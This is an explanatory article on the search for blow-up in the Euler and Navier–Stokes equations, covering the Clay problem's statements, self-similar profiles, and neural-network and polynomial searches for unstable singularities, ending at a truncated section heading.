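# The 2026 results that challenged AI searches for blow-up in fluid equations

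## The fluid equations, the million-dollar question and the June 2026 report

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how an incompressible fluid such as water moves, and the Euler equations describe the same fluid without friction. A solution blows up, or forms a singularity, if it starts out smooth or nearly smooth and some quantity, such as the fluid's speed or rate of spin, becomes infinite in a finite time. Whether the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each since 2000. On 11 June 2026 the journalist Joseph Howlett reported on the search for an answer in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*. He reported that experts who had once thought a solution was centuries away were naming the problem as the next of the seven to be solved,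 and that artificial intelligence (AI) had helped with some of the recent progress. He also gave reasons to doubt that AI would solve the problem.

In September 2025, a group that included Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and a team at Google DeepMind posted a preprint on a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder. Their neural network had found a point near the cylinder's wall where the speed appeared to become infinite. Howlett wrote that a proof might take years. In February, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler* that certain frictionless blow-ups must shrink at or above a minimum rate, fast enough that friction could not be neglected once it was restored. The result applies to blow-ups with symmetry about an axis, the kind the network had looked for. According to Howlett, this means that practically none of them would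 carry over to Navier–Stokes.

The March result, *Incompressible Euler Blowup Below the $C^{1,\frac{1}{3}}$ Threshold* (Shkoller, 2026), is a proof that a frictionless fluid can blow up without a wall. Steve Shkoller, who teaches at the University of California, Davis, worked it out by hand on an iPad. He has surfed since childhood, and he told Howlett that the idea came while he lay injured on a couch and imagined himself on a gigantic wave.

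Howlett argued that computers can handle only simplified versions of the problem, such as flows with an axis of symmetry, and that these versions do not lead to Navier–Stokes. Howlett concluded that the search might demand a feeling for fluids "too squishy to embed" in any current AI, and the subheading refers to "a more human path forward". A theorem supports the claim that simplified flows do not lead to Navier–Stokes, but only for one class of flows. Numerical simulation does require simplification, but large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, can also attempt a proof without simulating anything. Howlett noted that the DeepMind program had little in common with these models. The preference for human intuition was a forecast that only later work could test.

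On 8 September, less than three months after the June article, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. On 20 November, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed proofs, made with heavy use of AI, that both the Euler and the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. The February theorem remains valid alongside these proofs. How much of the wider inference also holds depends on exactly what each result assumes, and explaining those assumptions requires the equations.

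### The two sets of equations

The institute's official description of the problem, by Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, sets the equations out component by component. In the shorter vector notation they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0.$$

The unknowns are the fluid's velocity $u(x,t)$, which has three components, and its pressure $p(x,t)$ at each point $x$ and time $t$. The formula on the left stands for three equations, one for each component of the velocity. It is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, applied to a small parcel of fluid. Its terms have the following meanings.

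- $\partial u/\partial t$ is the change in velocity at a fixed place.
- $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ is the further change that a parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. The velocity multiplies its own rate of change here, which makes the equations nonlinear and hard.
- $-\nabla p$ is the push from high pressure towards low.
- $\nu\,\Delta u$ is friction. It draws the velocity at each point towards the average of the velocities around it, and the positive number $\nu$, the viscosity, sets how strongly.
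- $f$ is an outside force, such as gravity.

The remaining equation, $\operatorname{div} u = 0$, means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the Euler equations.

Incompressibility makes both sets of equations much harder because no region of the fluid can move independently of the rest. Elgindi (2025), in *Dynamics of Ideal Fluid Flows*, a survey of the Euler equations, illustrates this with the example of moving one region a short distance to the right. The fluid in front has to get out of the way, and so does the fluid in front of that. The pressure carries this adjustment across the whole fluid at once, an effect mathematicians call non-locality. A proof of blow-up at one point therefore has to control the flow everywhere else too, or at least show that the distant fluid cannot interfere.

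Long before 2026, mathematicians knew that any smooth starting velocity gives a smooth solution for at least a short time, as Fefferman notes. The longest time it lasts is called the blow-up time. They also knew that in two dimensions, smooth solutions to both the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations last forever. In three dimensions, the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a weaker, averaged sense, which Jean Leray constructed in 1934, but nobody knew whether those were smooth or even unique. Later work showed that any singular points must be sparse and cannot form a path through time, so an infinite speed could appear at a point but could not persist and travel with the fluid.

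A blow-up would mark a place where the equations stop describing a fluid. It would not mean that real water can move infinitely fast, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, whereas water consists of molecules. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that singularities therefore have no immediate practical consequences.

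### How spin can become infinite

Most of the work on blow-up follows the vorticity, $\omega = \nabla\times u$, which measures the local rate and axis of spin. For a fluid with no friction and no outside force, it obeys

$$\frac{\partial \omega}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)\omega = (\omega\cdot\nabla)u.$$

The pressure no longer appears. The left side is the change in a parcel's spin as the flow carries it along, and the right side is the vortex-stretching term. If the flow stretches a spinning column of fluid, the column becomes thinner, because its volume cannot change, and it spins faster, as a skater does when drawing in the arms. In a two-dimensional flow, the axis of spin points out of the plane, so the flow cannot stretch it. The maximum vorticity therefore never increases, which is why two-dimensional fluids do not blow up.

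In three dimensions the stretching can feed on itself. The vorticity determines the velocity through a formula known as the Biot–Savart law, which adds up contributions from the whole fluid, and as a rough guide the velocity's rate of change in space is as large as the vorticity. The stretching term then has about the size of $\omega$ times $\omega$. The simplest equation with this property is

$$x' = x^2, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}, \quad T = \frac{1}{x(0)}.$$

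Suppose $x' = x^2$ and $x$ starts at 1. It takes half a unit of time to reach 2, a quarter more to reach 4, an eighth more to reach 8, and so on. These times add up to 1, so $x$ becomes infinite at time 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, $x' = x$, every doubling takes the same time, so $x$ never becomes infinite in finite time. Constantin and colleagues obtain the first equation for a frictionless flow that keeps its shape while its vorticity grows in strength $A(t)$. With a suitable choice of units, $A' = A^2$, so the strength must follow $1/(T-t)$, where $T$ is the time of blow-up.

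A real flow may behave differently from the toy equation because the fluid also carries vorticity, possibly away from where the stretching is strongest. Elgindi's survey describes two one-dimensional models that illustrate this. The Constantin–Lax–Majda model includes stretching and non-locality but omits the carrying, and an exact formula shows that its solutions blow up from a large class of starting states. The De Gregorio model also includes the carrying, and mathematicians expect its smooth solutions on a circle to last forever.

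Very fast growth is also not enough for a blow-up. Elgindi gives examples of three-dimensional flows in which the vorticity grows as the exponential of an exponential but is finite at every moment. Such growth is hard to tell from a blow-up on a computer, because simulations have finite resolution. Fefferman warned that many computations appeared to show the Euler equations blowing up, but that their extreme numerical instability made it very hard to draw reliable conclusions.

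The usual test for a true Euler blow-up is the Beale–Kato–Majda criterion. It states that a smooth solution without forcing can break down at time $T$ only if

$$\int_0^{T} \max_x |\omega(x,t)|\,dt = \infty.$$

So the maximum vorticity must become infinite, and fast enough that its integral over time is infinite too. If it grows like $1/(T-t)$, the integral diverges, though only logarithmically. If it grows like $1/\sqrt{T-t}$, the integral is $2\sqrt{T}$ and the solution stays smooth past $T$, so there is no blow-up at that time. The criterion is useful in numerical work because it reduces a question about the whole flow to the size of one quantity. For Navier–Stokes, the velocity itself must also become unbounded at a blow-up, which is how Howlett's article describes the problem.

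In a companion result, Peter Constantin, Charles Fefferman and Andrew Majda showed that if the speed of a frictionless fluid stays bounded up to the blow-up time, the direction of the vorticity must become irregular. Elgindi takes this as a hint that a singularity may form more readily where the vorticity is zero, for instance on an axis of symmetry, because the direction can jump there even in a smooth flow.

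### What the Clay problem asks

Fefferman's description gives "reasonable leeway to solvers", because a proof of any one of four statements would answer the problem. Statements A and B are titled "Existence and smoothness", and C and D are titled "Breakdown". All four concern three dimensions and positive viscosity.

| Statement | What a solver must prove | Space | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
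| A | Every smooth starting velocity has a solution that stays smooth forever | Whole space | None |
| B | The same | Periodic | None |
| C | For some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force, no solution stays smooth forever | Whole space | Any smooth force |
| D | The same | Periodic | Any smooth force |

Neither whole space nor periodic space has walls. In whole space, the fluid extends infinitely in every direction, and in periodic space, the flow repeats exactly from one unit cube to the next.

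"Smooth" means that derivatives of every order exist. In the whole-space statements, the starting velocity must also fade faster than any power of the distance, and the force must fade this fast in both space and time. A solution counts only if its kinetic energy stays bounded. These conditions rule out some easy answers. Constantin and colleagues point out that smooth Euler solutions with infinite energy were already known to blow up, but these cannot be used for the prize. An erratum to Fefferman's text adds a similar condition to the periodic statements, requiring the pressure to repeat along with the velocity. Otherwise, a pressure that rises steadily in one direction could accelerate the whole fluid as a block, at any rate. Elgindi mentions the same trick as a reason for restricting behavior at infinity.

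A and B set the force to zero, while C and D let the solver choose it. C is therefore weaker than the denial of A, and A and C could both be true, because a fluid with no force on it might always stay smooth while a suitable smooth force could make it blow up. An unforced blow-up from a permitted starting flow would disprove A and also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force. A blow-up that needs a nonzero force would prove C but leave A undecided.

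OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves C and D by applying a smooth force to a fluid that starts at rest. This fully answers the problem as Fefferman posed it, but the unforced case remained open until the November proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), of 11 September, describes the problem as "apparently" settled and calls the prize process "deliberately unhurried". According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute still listed the problem as "active" in late November, and its rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

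The Euler equations are not on the list, but Fefferman called the same questions about them "open and very important". Most of the results before September 2026 concern the Euler equations.

### Self-similar flows, symmetry and roughness

Searching among all possible flows is hopeless, so mathematicians narrow the field. The most common way is to look for a self-similar blow-up, one in which the flow keeps a single shape while it shrinks and intensifies. In terms of the vorticity,

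$$\omega(x,t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\,\Omega\!\left(\frac{x}{(T-t)^{\gamma}}\right),$$

where the blow-up happens at the point $x=0$ at time $T$. The function $\Omega$ is the profile, the fixed shape. The factor in front is the $1/(T-t)$ of the toy equation. The similarity exponent $\gamma$ sets how fast the shape shrinks, its width being proportional to $(T-t)^{\gamma}$. Take $\gamma = 1/2$ as an illustration. When the time left falls to a hundredth of what it was, the vorticity is a hundred times greater, the shape ten times narrower and the fluid ten times faster. In general the speed grows like $(T-t)^{\gamma-1}$, so that for any $\gamma$ below 1 it becomes infinite along with the vorticity.

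The attraction of this form is that time disappears from the problem. Write $y$ for the rescaled position $x/(T-t)^{\gamma}$ and $U$ for the velocity profile that belongs to $\Omega$. On substituting the formula into the Euler equations, every term acquires the same factor $(T-t)^{-2}$. Dividing by it leaves

$$\Omega + \gamma\,(y\cdot\nabla)\Omega + (U\cdot\nabla)\Omega = (\Omega\cdot\nabla)U.$$

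Computers can't represent infinity, so instead of following a flow towards it, researchers look for a fixed, finite shape and a number $\gamma$ that together satisfy this equation. A neural network can search for both. The value of $\gamma$ determines whether friction would be strong enough to prevent the blow-up, and the February theorem restricts that value.

A blow-up need not have this form. Constantin and colleagues call the link between singularities and local self-similarity "rather tenuous" for incompressible fluids because the distant fluid matters. Shkoller objected for a different reason. He told Howlett that a fixed shape is like one frame of a film, and he wanted the whole film, with entirely new fluid in every frame.

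Assuming symmetry further reduces the range of flows to consider. We can describe each point by its distance $r$ from a central axis, its angle $\theta$ around the axis and its height $z$. A flow is axisymmetric if its velocity components do not depend on $\theta$, which reduces the number of space variables from three to two. The velocity component around the axis is called the swirl. Stirred coffee has swirl, but a smoke ring does not, because its air moves only inward, outward and along the axis.

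In a three-dimensional axisymmetric flow without swirl, vorticity runs in rings around the axis. Without friction, the vorticity of each ring divided by its radius stays constant as the ring moves, so a ring can gain vorticity only by widening. This is enough to rule out blow-up if the starting flow is smooth and fades at large distances. The argument fails if the starting flow is so rough that the vorticity divided by the radius is infinite at the axis, and several of the proofs described later rely on such flows.

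The standard measure of such roughness is the class $C^{1,\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A velocity $u$ belongs to it if its first derivatives are continuous and

$$\sup_x |\nabla u(x)| + \sup_{x\neq y}\frac{|\nabla u(x)-\nabla u(y)|}{|x-y|^{\alpha}} < \infty.$$

In words, the first derivatives are bounded, and between two points at distance $d$ they differ by at most a constant times $d^{\alpha}$. If the constant is 1 and the distance is 0.001, the derivatives can differ by up to 0.001 with $\alpha = 1$, 0.1 with $\alpha = 1/3$, and about 0.5 with $\alpha = 1/10$, so a smaller $\alpha$ permits a rougher flow. A theorem from the 1920s shows that, for any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the Euler equations still have a unique solution from each such starting velocity for at least a short time. However, these velocities are much less smooth than the Clay problem requires.

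### Four ways to relax the problem

Before September 2026 nobody could prove blow-up for the Clay problem as stated, so mathematicians worked on easier versions. There are four main ways to make the problem easier, and results combine them differently.

One way to simplify the problem is to remove viscosity, which gives the Euler equations. Nothing then damps the growth of vorticity, and researchers hoped that an Euler blow-up might be strong enough to survive when viscosity was restored. Howlett recalls that this approach had already worked for compressible fluids, such as air, in 2022. The DeepMind candidates and Shkoller's proof both concern the Euler equations, so they are relevant to the prize only if their blow-ups can survive with viscosity.

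One can also add a wall, which the fluid piles up against because it cannot pass through. In 2013, a computer simulation of fluid in a cylinder by Guo Luo and Thomas Hou gave the first widely credited picture of an Euler blow-up. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that smooth flows can blow up when there is a boundary. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that with a wall, the singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with the boundary, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

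Another route to blow-up is to start from rough data. Tarek Elgindi's *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for $C^{1,\alpha}$ Solutions to the Incompressible Euler Equations* (2019) opened this route by proving blow-up in the whole space for very small $\alpha$. Shkoller also starts from a $C^{1,\alpha}$ velocity and extends the range of $\alpha$. Constantin and colleagues see a common weakness in the self-similar blow-ups reported up to early 2026, which is that every one had either a boundary or non-smooth vorticity. They regard each of these features as a remnant of the compression that makes blow-up easier in a gas.

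The last relaxation is forcing, which is meaningful only if the force stays smooth up to and including the moment of blow-up. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes an equation of motion abstractly as $N(u) = f$, where $u$ is the flow and $f$ is the force. Anyone can choose an incompressible flow $u$ that blows up and define the force as $N(u)$, but that force generally becomes infinite too, which proves nothing. The difficulty is to find a flow whose enormous acceleration, pressure and friction cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth. Statements C and D allow only forcing of this kind.

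Axial symmetry also makes the work easier, but it is not on this list because it only restricts where one looks. An axisymmetric blow-up that met the other conditions would count in full. A theorem that excludes axisymmetric blow-ups, however, would not rule out blow-up in other flows. The blow-up in the unforced Euler proof that OpenAI announced in September has no axis of symmetry. In November, Bang and Cheskidov (2026) still listed unforced, axisymmetric Euler blow-up from smooth data in the whole space as an open problem in *Sharp Finite-Time Blow-Up for Unforced Axisymmetric Euler Without Swirl via Multiscale Data*. The neural-network search would have to find such a blow-up if its domain had no wall.

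## Numerical searches with neural networks

The cylinder in which the DeepMind collaboration searched comes from an older computer simulation. In *Potentially Singular Solutions of the 3D Incompressible Euler Equations*, Luo and Hou (2013) simulated a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder of radius 1, with a flow that repeats along the axis. At the start, the fluid only rotates about the axis, and most of the rotation is close to the wall. The direction of rotation reverses halfway along each repeat, at a plane where the fluid does not rotate. Rotating fluid presses outward on the wall, so the pressure along the wall is lowest at this plane. Fluid therefore flows along the wall towards the plane from both sides, meets there and turns inward. This concentrates the vorticity in a ring where the plane meets the wall.

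The maximum vorticity grew by a factor of 300 million. To resolve it, Luo and Hou refined their grid wherever the vorticity concentrated, until the spacing near the ring corresponded to three trillion points per unit of length. They estimated that the vorticity would become infinite at time 0.0035056, approximately, and stopped the run at 0.003505, about 0.02 percent short of that time.

No simulation can follow a flow all the way to blow-up. A computer stores the flow at finitely many points and advances it in finite time steps, and the spacing and the steps would both have to shrink without limit. The time of blow-up is therefore always an extrapolation, and earlier extrapolations had failed. In 1993, for example, Robert Kerr predicted from a simulation that a pair of vortex tubes would blow up at time 18.7. Hou and a colleague later repeated the calculation at higher resolution, from nearly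 the same starting flow, and reached time 19 without finding a blow-up. Luo and Hou blame most such false predictions on coarse grids and careless extrapolation.

### One shape instead of one moment

Near the ring, the cross-section of the simulated flow seemed to keep its shape as it shrank, as in a self-similar blow-up. Mathematicians could therefore look for the profile and the exponent γ directly. The survey *Singularity Formation* (2026) lists successes of this approach for compressible and incompressible fluids.

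The simplest equation in which to see this at work is the Burgers equation,

$$u_t + u\,u_x = 0.$$

It describes particles on a line, each of which keeps its own velocity $u$ forever. Where fast particles are behind slow ones they catch up, and the graph of velocity against position steepens until its slope is infinite. Suppose this happens at $x=0$ and $t=1$, and look for a solution of the form

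$$u = (1-t)^{\gamma-1}\,U(y), \qquad y = \frac{x}{(1-t)^{\gamma}}.$$

Substituting this into the Burgers equation removes the time and leaves an equation for the profile,

$$-(\gamma-1)\,U + (\gamma y + U)\,U' = 0.$$

If we treat $y$ as a function of $U$ instead of the reverse, the equation becomes linear and has the solution

$$y = -U - C\,U^{n}, \qquad n = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1},$$

where the positive constant $C$ only sets the scale. (For negative $U$, the last term is $+C|U|^n$, which makes the profile antisymmetric.) Every γ above 1 gives a curve, but most of the curves have a flaw at the origin. With γ = 1.4, for instance, $n$ is 3.5, and the fourth derivative of the profile is infinite there. The curve is smooth only if $n$ is an odd whole number. Since γ = n/(n−1), the values $n = 3, 5, 7$ and so on give γ = 3/2, 5/4, 7/6 and so on. Smoothness has reduced a continuous range of exponents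 to a list of separate ones. Researchers have evidence that the same happens in many fluid equations, and in a few cases a proof.

Only the profile with γ = 3/2 is stable. Since each particle keeps its velocity, its position at time $t$ is its starting position plus $ut$. A flow that starts from the profile with $n=5$ and $C=1$ therefore obeys $x = -(1-t)u - u^5$. Now disturb the start slightly by adding a small multiple ε of $u^3$:

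$$x = -(1-t)\,u - \varepsilon u^3 - u^5.$$

Near the point of blow-up $u$ is tiny, so $u^3$ is far larger than $u^5$, and the cubic term eventually dominates however small ε is. If ε is positive, the flow blows up with the $n=3$ profile. If ε is negative, the slope becomes infinite slightly earlier at two other points, also with the $n=3$ profile. Relative to the shrinking profile, the disturbance grows like $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-t}$, which is a thousandfold increase when a millionth of the time remains. The $n=3$ profile does not have this instability, because a small term in $u$ or $u^2$ only shifts the time and place of the blow-up. The $n=7$ profile has two instabilities, because a small term in either $u^3$ or $u^5$ can grow in this way.

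Ordinary simulations miss the unstable profiles because rounding and the finite grid disturb the flow at every step, and the disturbance grows until the flow has left the profile. Similarly, a simulated pencil balanced on its tip soon falls over, even though the position in which it would balance is easy to calculate. Solving the profile equation is like calculating that position. It doesn't follow the flow through time, so disturbances have no chance to grow.

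### How a physics-informed neural network works

Unlike the Burgers equation, the cylinder problem has no known explicit solution. Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster therefore used a physics-informed neural network in *Asymptotic self-similar blow-up profile for three-dimensional axisymmetric Euler equations...* (2022). They tested the method on the Burgers equation, where it works as follows.

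1. A neural network stands in for the unknown profile. Its input is a position $y$ and its output is a number, the value of $U$ there. Between them is a smooth formula with about 900 adjustable numbers, called weights.
2. The researchers build in what they already know. The profile should be antisymmetric, so they take the network's output at $y$, subtract its output at $-y$ and halve the result. This is antisymmetric whatever the weights are.
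3. The computer inserts the profile into the equation and works out the residual, which is the amount by which the left side differs from zero. Because the network is an explicit formula, the computer can differentiate it without a grid.
4. A single number, the loss, measures the total failure. It is the average squared residual over many points, plus penalties for breaking other conditions. For Burgers one such condition is $U(-2)=1$. Without it the network could satisfy the equation perfectly with $U=0$ everywhere.
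5. An optimiser changes the weights, a little at a time, to make the loss smaller. It treats γ as one more adjustable number.

The process uses no measurements and no simulated flows. The equation and the conditions supply the entire target.

The Burgers equation has a solution, smooth or not, for every γ above 1, so finding the γ of a smooth solution takes an extra step. A network of this type is always smooth, so it cannot reproduce a non-smooth solution exactly, and a peak in the residual remains at the origin. The researchers therefore confined γ to a window around each expected value and penalised higher derivatives of the residual near the origin. The optimiser converged to γ = 3/2 in one window and 5/4 in the other, with errors of about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. Each run took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

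### The profile at the cylinder wall

Close to Luo and Hou's ring, the wall looks flat, and the flow in cross-section behaves like a two-dimensional fluid beside it. The square of the swirl acts like temperature in an unevenly heated fluid, where buoyancy drives circulation. The Boussinesq equations describe such a fluid. They differ from the Euler equations near the wall by terms that vanish as the blow-up approaches, so both have the same limiting profile.

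In 2022 Wang and colleagues represented this profile with five networks, one each for the two components of velocity, the vorticity and the two derivatives of the temperature. The loss combined six equations and eight other conditions, including that no fluid crosses the wall. The team used 10,000 points, packed most densely near the origin, and stretched the coordinates so that inputs between −30 and 30 covered distances up to about five trillion.

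When they fixed γ at 4, the residuals fell to about $10^{-4}$ nearly everywhere but stayed between 0.01 and 0.1 at the origin, even when they added more points there. When they let γ vary and penalized roughness, the peak in the residuals disappeared and γ converged to 2.917 ± 0.002. The residuals were about a hundred thousand times smaller than the solution. Training took 16 hours on one processor.

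Luo and Hou's simulation is an independent check because it followed the flow through time without assuming a profile. It indicated an exponent of about 2.9. The growth of the vorticity also agrees. In the self-similar form, the swirl near the ring is proportional to $(T-t)^{\gamma/2-1}$ and varies over a distance proportional to $(T-t)^{\gamma}$. Its contribution to the vorticity therefore grows like $(T-t)^{-(1+\gamma/2)}$, a power of about −2.46, compared with the roughly −5/2 that Luo and Hou measured.

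The same paper applied the method to the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid in which vorticity determines velocity non-locally. It found the stable profile, with γ ≈ 2.18, and an unstable one, with γ ≈ 1.61. Here too the network's result matched an independent calculation, as Jens Eggers and Marco Fontelos had already found the unstable profile.

With the lower exponent, blow-up can occur despite stronger friction. At a given time before blow-up, a smaller γ gives a wider shape, on which friction acts more weakly. One can add friction of adjustable strength α to the CCF equation, where α = 2 corresponds to ordinary viscosity. Friction is negligible near the blow-up if α is below 1/γ. This limit is 0.46 for the stable profile, within the range where mathematicians already knew that blow-up occurs. For the unstable profile it is about 0.62, inside the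 range between 1/2 and 1 where the question was open. The authors suggested that unstable Euler profiles might lead to a Navier–Stokes blow-up in the same way.

### Unstable profiles and the work with Google DeepMind

Three years later a larger group, including researchers at Google DeepMind, searched systematically for unstable profiles. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Wang, Bennani and colleagues wrote that blow-ups in fluids without walls are expected to be unstable, so methods that find only stable ones would miss them. A wall can stabilise a blow-up. In *Potential singularity of the 3D Euler equations in the interior domain* (2021), Hou had called the wall essential to the stable singularity that he and Luo had computed.

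The group studied the CCF equation, the Boussinesq equations and the incompressible porous medium (IPM) equation, which describes fluid seeping through material such as soil. In the last two cases, the fluid was bounded by a wall. The papers report λ, which equals γ − 1, and this report converts their values to γ. For IPM and Boussinesq, the exponents below come from formulas that the group fitted to its results.

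| Equation | Profiles found | γ, from stable to most unstable | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCF (one dimension) | 1 stable, 2 unstable | 2.18, 1.61, 1.47 | about $10^{-13}$ for the first two, $10^{-7}$ for the last |
| IPM with a wall | 1 stable, 3 unstable | about 2.03, 1.47, 1.31, 1.23 | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| Boussinesq with a wall (the cylinder problem) | 1 stable, 3 unstable | about 2.92, 2.40, 2.25, 2.19 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

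The group also found a possible fourth unstable Boussinesq profile but could not compute its exponent reliably. Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) rightly called the results "new candidates in simpler versions of the problem".

In all the cylinder profiles, the vorticity becomes infinite while the speed stays finite. The speed in cross-section near the ring is proportional to $(T-t)^{\gamma-1}$, which tends to zero when γ is above 1. The swirl there also tends to zero, because γ is above 2. The June article in Scientific American was therefore wrong to describe a point of apparently infinite speed. It also said the group simulated the fluid, but the network solved for a fixed profile.

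Much of the improvement in accuracy came from the optimiser. Standard methods follow the slope of the loss downhill, which is slow when the loss forms a long, narrow valley. The group used the Gauss–Newton method, which also takes the valley's curvature into account. If θ is the list of weights and $L$ the loss, each step has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - (G + \delta I)^{-1}\,\nabla L.$$

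Here $\nabla L$ is the slope, and the matrix $G$ approximates the curvature using the derivatives of the residuals. The small term $\delta I$, a multiple of the identity matrix, prevents steps that are too large. $G$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 10,000 weights needs 100 million entries. That is manageable for these small networks, but the matrix for a language model would be far too large. The optimiser reduced the largest residual of the unstable CCF profile with γ ≈ 1.61 to about $10^{-8}$ in three hours on one processor.

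The group then froze the trained network and trained a second one to represent the first one's remaining error. Because that error is small, its square is negligible and the equation for it is almost linear. The second stage improved the accuracy of two of the CCF profiles by five orders of magnitude, to about $10^{-13}$, the limit set by rounding in double-precision arithmetic.

The group also built more of the known mathematics into the networks. Far from the blow-up, for example, the fluid should barely change in the last moments. In the self-similar form, this requires the profile's vorticity to fall off like $|y|^{-1/\gamma}$, so that the powers of $T-t$ cancel. The group multiplied the network's output by a factor with this decay, so the network did not have to learn it. Constantin and colleagues give the same decay for profiles without a wall.

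Treating γ as an ordinary weight proved unreliable for the unstable profiles, and the group developed two alternatives. One is an exact relation. If the Boussinesq profile is smooth at the origin, then

$$\gamma = -2 - 2\,\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial y_1}(0,0),$$

where $U_1$ is the velocity along the wall. The computer can read the slope from the current profile and update γ. For the stable profile the slope is about −2.46, and the minus sign means that the fluid is converging on the origin. The other alternative is to train the network at a fixed γ and record the residual at the origin, including its sign. The sign changes as γ passes the correct value, and near that value the residual is roughly proportional to the error in γ. A straight line through two trials therefore gives a better guess for the next. Afterwards the group retrained the networks at slightly wrong exponents and confirmed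 that the residual rose on both sides.

### The pattern in the exponents

In each family the exponent fell as the instability increased. If $k$ counts the unstable profiles, with $k=0$ for the stable one, the group's fitted formulas are

$$\gamma_k \approx 2 + \frac{1}{1.4187k + 1.0863} \ \text{(Boussinesq)}, \qquad \gamma_k \approx 1 + \frac{1}{1.1459k + 0.9723} \ \text{(IPM)}.$$

The group also looked for directions in which a small disturbance would grow, and found exactly $k$ of them for the $k$-th unstable profile. The Burgers profiles have the same pattern, which suggests that the group did not miss any profile in the range it searched. However, the group counted only disturbances with the same symmetry as the profile, and assumed that they grow without oscillating. The profiles could have further instabilities to less symmetric disturbances.

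The formulas were meant to guide searches for further profiles. Two months later, in *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) found a fourth unstable IPM profile, with γ ≈ 1.199. One formula had predicted γ ≈ 1.180, which was close enough to be a useful starting guess, but the difference is far larger than the numerical error. They fitted new coefficients, and the formulas are best regarded as summaries of a few data points.

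If the Boussinesq formula is roughly right, it also counts against using the cylinder family to reach Navier–Stokes. In the formula, γ levels off at 2 as instability increases, but ordinary viscosity becomes negligible only when γ is below 1/2. The group had expected greater instability to make viscosity easier to treat as a small correction, as had happened for compressible fluids. A fluid without walls would need a different family of profiles.

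### What a small residual proves

A small residual shows that a function almost satisfies the equation, but not that an exact solution exists nearby. For example, $x=0$ leaves a residual of only $10^{-8}$ in the equation $x^2 + 10^{-8} = 0$, which has no real solution. To rule out such a near miss, one has to prove how strongly small changes in the profile affect the residual. A precise candidate makes such a proof possible, and the group considered its $10^{-13}$ residuals for the CCF equation small enough to start one. The accuracy required differs from problem to problem.

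The November 2025 work shows how a small residual can mislead. It trained networks several times for the fourth unstable IPM profile, with the same exponent but different random starting weights. Every run reached a residual of about $10^{-6}$, but the resulting profiles differed by about $10^{-4}$ on average and by up to $10^{-3}$ where the profile was steepest, so they could not all have been accurate to $10^{-6}$. The optimiser had mainly reduced errors in the steep region, where errors in the equation are naturally large, and had done little to reduce them elsewhere. After the residual was divided by the local steepness, repeated runs agreed to about $10^{-8}$. This change and a second stage of training brought all three CCF profiles to about $10^{-13}$ and the IPM profiles to between $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-13}$.

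Failing to find a profile does not prove that none exists. Wang and colleagues looked for a third unstable CCF profile with γ between 1.455 and 1.471 and found only non-smooth solutions. They concluded that a third unstable profile, if one exists, must have a lower exponent and even steeper gradients. The method also cannot find a blow-up that its set-up excludes, however long the computer runs. The cylinder searches assumed axial symmetry, a mirror symmetry along the axis, a wall and a single fixed shape.

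### Networks, polynomials and language models

This kind of search also works without neural networks. Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos (2026), in *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations*, replaced them with polynomials, each covering a patch of the domain, and minimised the residual in much the same way. For the Burgers profile with γ = 3/2, their method needed 84 adjustable parameters and took 0.4 seconds. A neural network they trained for comparison took 159 seconds and had a slightly larger error. For the unstable CCF profile with γ ≈ 1.61, their method took 13 seconds, compared with the three hours reported by the DeepMind collaboration, and reached a far smaller residual. In the Boussinesq problem, their residuals near the origin were about as small as the neural network's.

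The comparison somewhat favors Yang and colleagues, because they took the CCF and Boussinesq exponents from the earlier work instead of searching for them. But they found the Burgers exponents themselves, with errors below $10^{-6}$. Their results suggest that the decisive step was turning blow-up into a least-squares problem for a fixed profile, and that the neural network was one convenient way to solve it. They also computed the profile for the stable cylinder exponent, using the DeepMind collaboration's refined value of γ ≈ 2.92056, which is slightly outside the error range given in 2022.

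A physics-informed network is also far smaller and more specialised than a language model. It has thousands or tens of thousands of weights, where a large language model has billions. Researchers train it from scratch for one profile of one equation, and it has no other use. It outputs only a function, whereas a language model can write a proof, which need not use a self-similar profile. A theorem that restricts self-similar profiles therefore restricts what the networks described here can find, but not what a language model can prove without such profiles.

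### Proofs and extensions since

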